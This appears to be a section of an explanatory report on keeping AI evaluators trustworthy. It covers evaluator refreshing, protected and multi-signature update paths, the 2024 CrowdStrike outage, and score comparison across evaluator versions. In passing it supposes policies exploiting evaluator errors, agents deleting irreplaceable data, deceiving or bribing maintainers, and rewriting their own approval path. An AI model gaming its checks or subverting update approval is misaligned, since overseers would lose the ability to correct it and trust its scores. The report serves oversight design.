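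Sparse feedback can make a test set last much longer. Pu and colleagues' REUSE method reveals only whether each candidate was promoted, and it divides its allowance for error among the possible sequences of decisions. Twenty yes-or-no decisions can lead a search to about a million candidates. A test set of about 22,000 examples is enough to evaluate a million classifiers chosen in advance, so it could support all twenty decisions. A reward that returns hundreds of thousands of verdicts gives far more feedback than a test set of that size could support.

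### When the first error does the harm

Refreshing an evaluator limits how often an agent can reuse an error, so it does little for irreversible actions, where the first accepted error causes the loss. If a gate wrongly allows a coding agent to delete a company's only copy of its records, refreshing the gate afterward won't restore them. By contrast, an evaluator that sometimes accepts badly formatted summaries does little damage until the policy produces thousands of them.

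For irreversible actions, a developer can limit either the number of tries or the error rate. If the checker wrongly accepts 1 candidate in 10,000, keeping the chance of any error below 1 percent means allowing no more than about 100 tries. Allowing 10,000 tries would require an error rate of about one in a million.

An audit before each action could achieve that rate if it caught 99 percent of the errors the gate accepts. But the audit may miss some errors for the same reasons the gate does. If it always missed half of the errors the gate accepts and caught 99 percent of the rest, the combined error rate would be about 1 in 20,000, and the chance of at least one error in 10,000 tries would be about 40 percent.

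The workload may be manageable because only irreversible actions need this treatment. An agent that takes 10,000 actions may delete or publish something in only 50 of them. Developers can also make some actions reversible, for example by holding deleted files for a month before erasing them. This gives people time to find the error and patch the gate.

Restoring an earlier version of the software isn't always enough. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give the example of an AI system that controls a power grid. If an unsafe update starts a series of failures, restoring the old controller won't stop them.

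### Locking out the agent or locking out everyone

Refreshing conflicts with the strictest form of locking, in which nobody can change the evaluator. An evaluator locked this way keeps every error it had when its developers finished it, like the evaluator in the first row of the reuse table. Refreshing requires an update path, and anyone who gains control of that path can replace the evaluator with one that accepts everything.

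Calling an evaluator "unmodifiable" can obscure whether only the agent is barred from changing it or everyone is. If only the agent is barred, human maintainers may still be able to repair the evaluator. Barring everyone leaves no maintainers for an agent to deceive or bribe, but it also prevents repairs. For an evaluator with known or likely blind spots, barring only the agent is usually better, provided the maintainers can keep control of the updates.

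Gong and colleagues recommend this kind of separation. A coding agent may propose new skills for itself, for example, but it shouldn't be able to modify the security tests or expand its own permissions. They argue that changes to an evaluator need the approval of an authority that the proposed update can't modify or replace. Otherwise, an agent could submit an update that also changes who approves the next one.

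Pu and colleagues describe two systems that keep the optimizer from changing its own checks. AHE leaves its verifier out of the files the system may edit, and L3M requires someone other than the optimizer to control the evaluation criteria. They add that developers still need to test whether the protected checks are adequate.

The update path also includes the training data. Retraining a reward model on the policy's outputs lets the policy influence its next evaluator, so developers need to check where the new data and labels came from.

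### Updates that need several approvals

Software distributors have long dealt with a similar problem, because anyone who controls a program's updates can install malicious code on its users' computers. The Update Framework is an open specification for protecting software update systems. A developer could use the same design to distribute new versions of an evaluator.

The Update Framework's main protection is to require valid signatures from k of n secret keys. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a particular file, but that anyone can check. *Roles and metadata* calls k the *signature threshold*. An attacker who steals fewer than k keys can't get a false update accepted.

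For example, suppose five people each hold a key, and each key has an independent 5 percent chance of being stolen. If an update needs only one signature, an attacker has a 23 percent chance of stealing enough keys to sign it. If it needs three, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. Requiring all five would lower the chance further, but one lost key would then block every update. These figures would not hold if an agent had access to all five people's computers, because the thefts would no longer be independent.

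The specification divides authority among four required roles, each with its own keys and threshold:

- *Root* names the keys that the system trusts for every role.
- *Targets* signs a list of approved files, with a hash (a short code calculated from the contents) for each one.
- *Snapshot* records which versions of these lists belong together.
- *Timestamp* regularly signs a statement of which snapshot is the latest.

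The last two roles matter for refreshing because an old evaluator can still have valid signatures. Suppose a policy has learned to exploit version 3, and developers release version 4 to fix the problem. Someone who can resend version 3 or hide version 4 can keep the exploit working without forging anything. The Update Framework is designed so that a computer rejects versions older than one it already knows about and detects when someone keeps sending it outdated information.

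If attackers steal fewer than k root keys, the remaining holders can replace the stolen ones through a normal update. If they steal k or more, the developers need another trusted channel to install new keys, and The Update Framework advises them to assume the attackers have already taken over affected machines. It therefore recommends keeping the root keys offline.

Signatures show who approved a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the file is any good. The Update Framework treats the files it distributes as "opaque", meaning it doesn't examine what they do. If three people sign a new evaluator after reading the same incomplete test report, the update will pass every check and carry any error the report missed to every machine. Adding signers helps only if some of them test the update separately.

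### A fast update that failed

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organizations that run critical services.

The update was a routine refresh of an evaluator. CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of an attack, and the company frequently sends it new patterns to look for. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, only 78 minutes later.

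According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition file for one type of pattern listed 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier patterns had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last position, so the program never needed to read the missing input. One of the new patterns required a specific match there, so the program tried to read a 21st input, went past the end of its data and crashed the whole system.

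CrowdStrike's checker for new patterns also assumed that there would be 21 inputs, so it passed the update. The automated tests for this pattern type used a fixed set of 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the last position. Four earlier releases of patterns of this type had worked, and CrowdStrike lists those successes among its reasons for trusting the new ones. An ordinary change triggered the checker's error, though nobody was trying to exploit it. Signatures would not have helped, because the update did come from CrowdStrike.

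CrowdStrike handled larger changes more cautiously. It released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, beginning with its own computers, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. The rapid pattern updates bypassed both protections. Afterwards, the company added checks on the number of inputs and gave customers more control over pattern updates. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that new patterns must now pass through successive groups of computers before wider release.

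If CrowdStrike's faulty update had gone first to 1 percent of the affected machines and stopped there, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. Withdrawing the update protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but didn't repair those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike reports that about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

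Staged release leaves the old evaluator in use on the remaining machines while the first group tests the new one. In the reuse model, each day of delay lets a policy that has found an exploit submit it another 1,000 times. Staging also works best for obvious failures such as crashes. A new evaluator that accepts more bad outputs could pass through every stage unless someone audits its verdicts.

### Comparing scores between versions

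Refreshing also makes progress harder to measure. If both the policy and the evaluator have changed, a change in score could come from either. Gong and colleagues recommend saving versions of the system and scoring them under more than one version of the evaluator. Pu and colleagues advise retesting the same saved versions whenever an evaluator changes.

Suppose a developer has two versions of a policy and two versions of an evaluator, with these illustrative scores:

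| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 70 | 60 |
| New policy | 85 | 62 |

The new policy scores higher than the old one under both evaluators. The reported score fell from 70 to 62 because the new evaluator is stricter, so someone who saw only the score reported at each stage would wrongly conclude that the policy had got worse. The gain is 15 points under the old evaluator but only 2 under the new one, so much of the apparent progress may have come from errors that the new evaluator has fixed. It could also have come from real improvements that the new evaluator measures poorly, and distinguishing the two requires an audit.

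Gong and colleagues define the change in risk from an update in the same way:

Δr = r(new system; J*, E*) − r(old system; J*, E*)

Here r is the measured risk, J* is an evaluator that stays fixed for the comparison, and E* is a fixed test environment. The fixed evaluator makes the comparison fair, but it becomes less useful as systems develop failures that it can't detect. New tests may reveal a failure that was there all along. Running them on older saved versions would show whether the failure is new.

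Developers can link a long series of evaluators by scoring at least one saved policy with both evaluators in each neighbouring pair, but the errors accumulate. If each link has an independent error of about 1 point, nine links have a combined error of about 3 points. Keeping one old evaluator as a permanent reference avoids this build-up, as long as no one uses it to train or select policies.

### Matching the remedy to the situation

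If a single error would be unacceptable, neither secrecy nor refreshing is enough. Otherwise, the choice depends mostly on how much feedback the policy gets and whether the developer can obtain reliable new labels. Without such labels, a new evaluator may repeat the old one's errors. Wolf and colleagues found that even with them, the gains from retraining reward models became small after about three rounds.

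| Situation | Queries allowed | Detail of feedback | Cost of one error | Independent labels | Remedy favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for training, with regular human review | Hundreds of thousands | Graded scores | Low | Steady supply | Refresh using labels for the current policy's outputs |
| Reward for training, with little human review | Hundreds of thousands | Graded scores | Low | Scarce | Limit training and save the labels for a held-out evaluator |
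| Choosing among finished models | Tens or hundreds | Accept or reject | Moderate | One fixed set | Secrecy, with a new test set when the old one has had too much use |
| Malware detector on customers' computers | Almost unlimited | Yes or no | Low to moderate, but attackers can repeat it | Steady supply | Frequent refreshing, with staged release and protected updates |
| Gate for reversible actions | Hundreds or thousands | Yes or no | Low | Some | Limit repeated attempts, patch known errors and undo the damage |
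| Gate for irreversible actions | As few as possible | Yes or no | Very high | Enough to audit each action | An independent audit before each action, with a strict limit on attempts |
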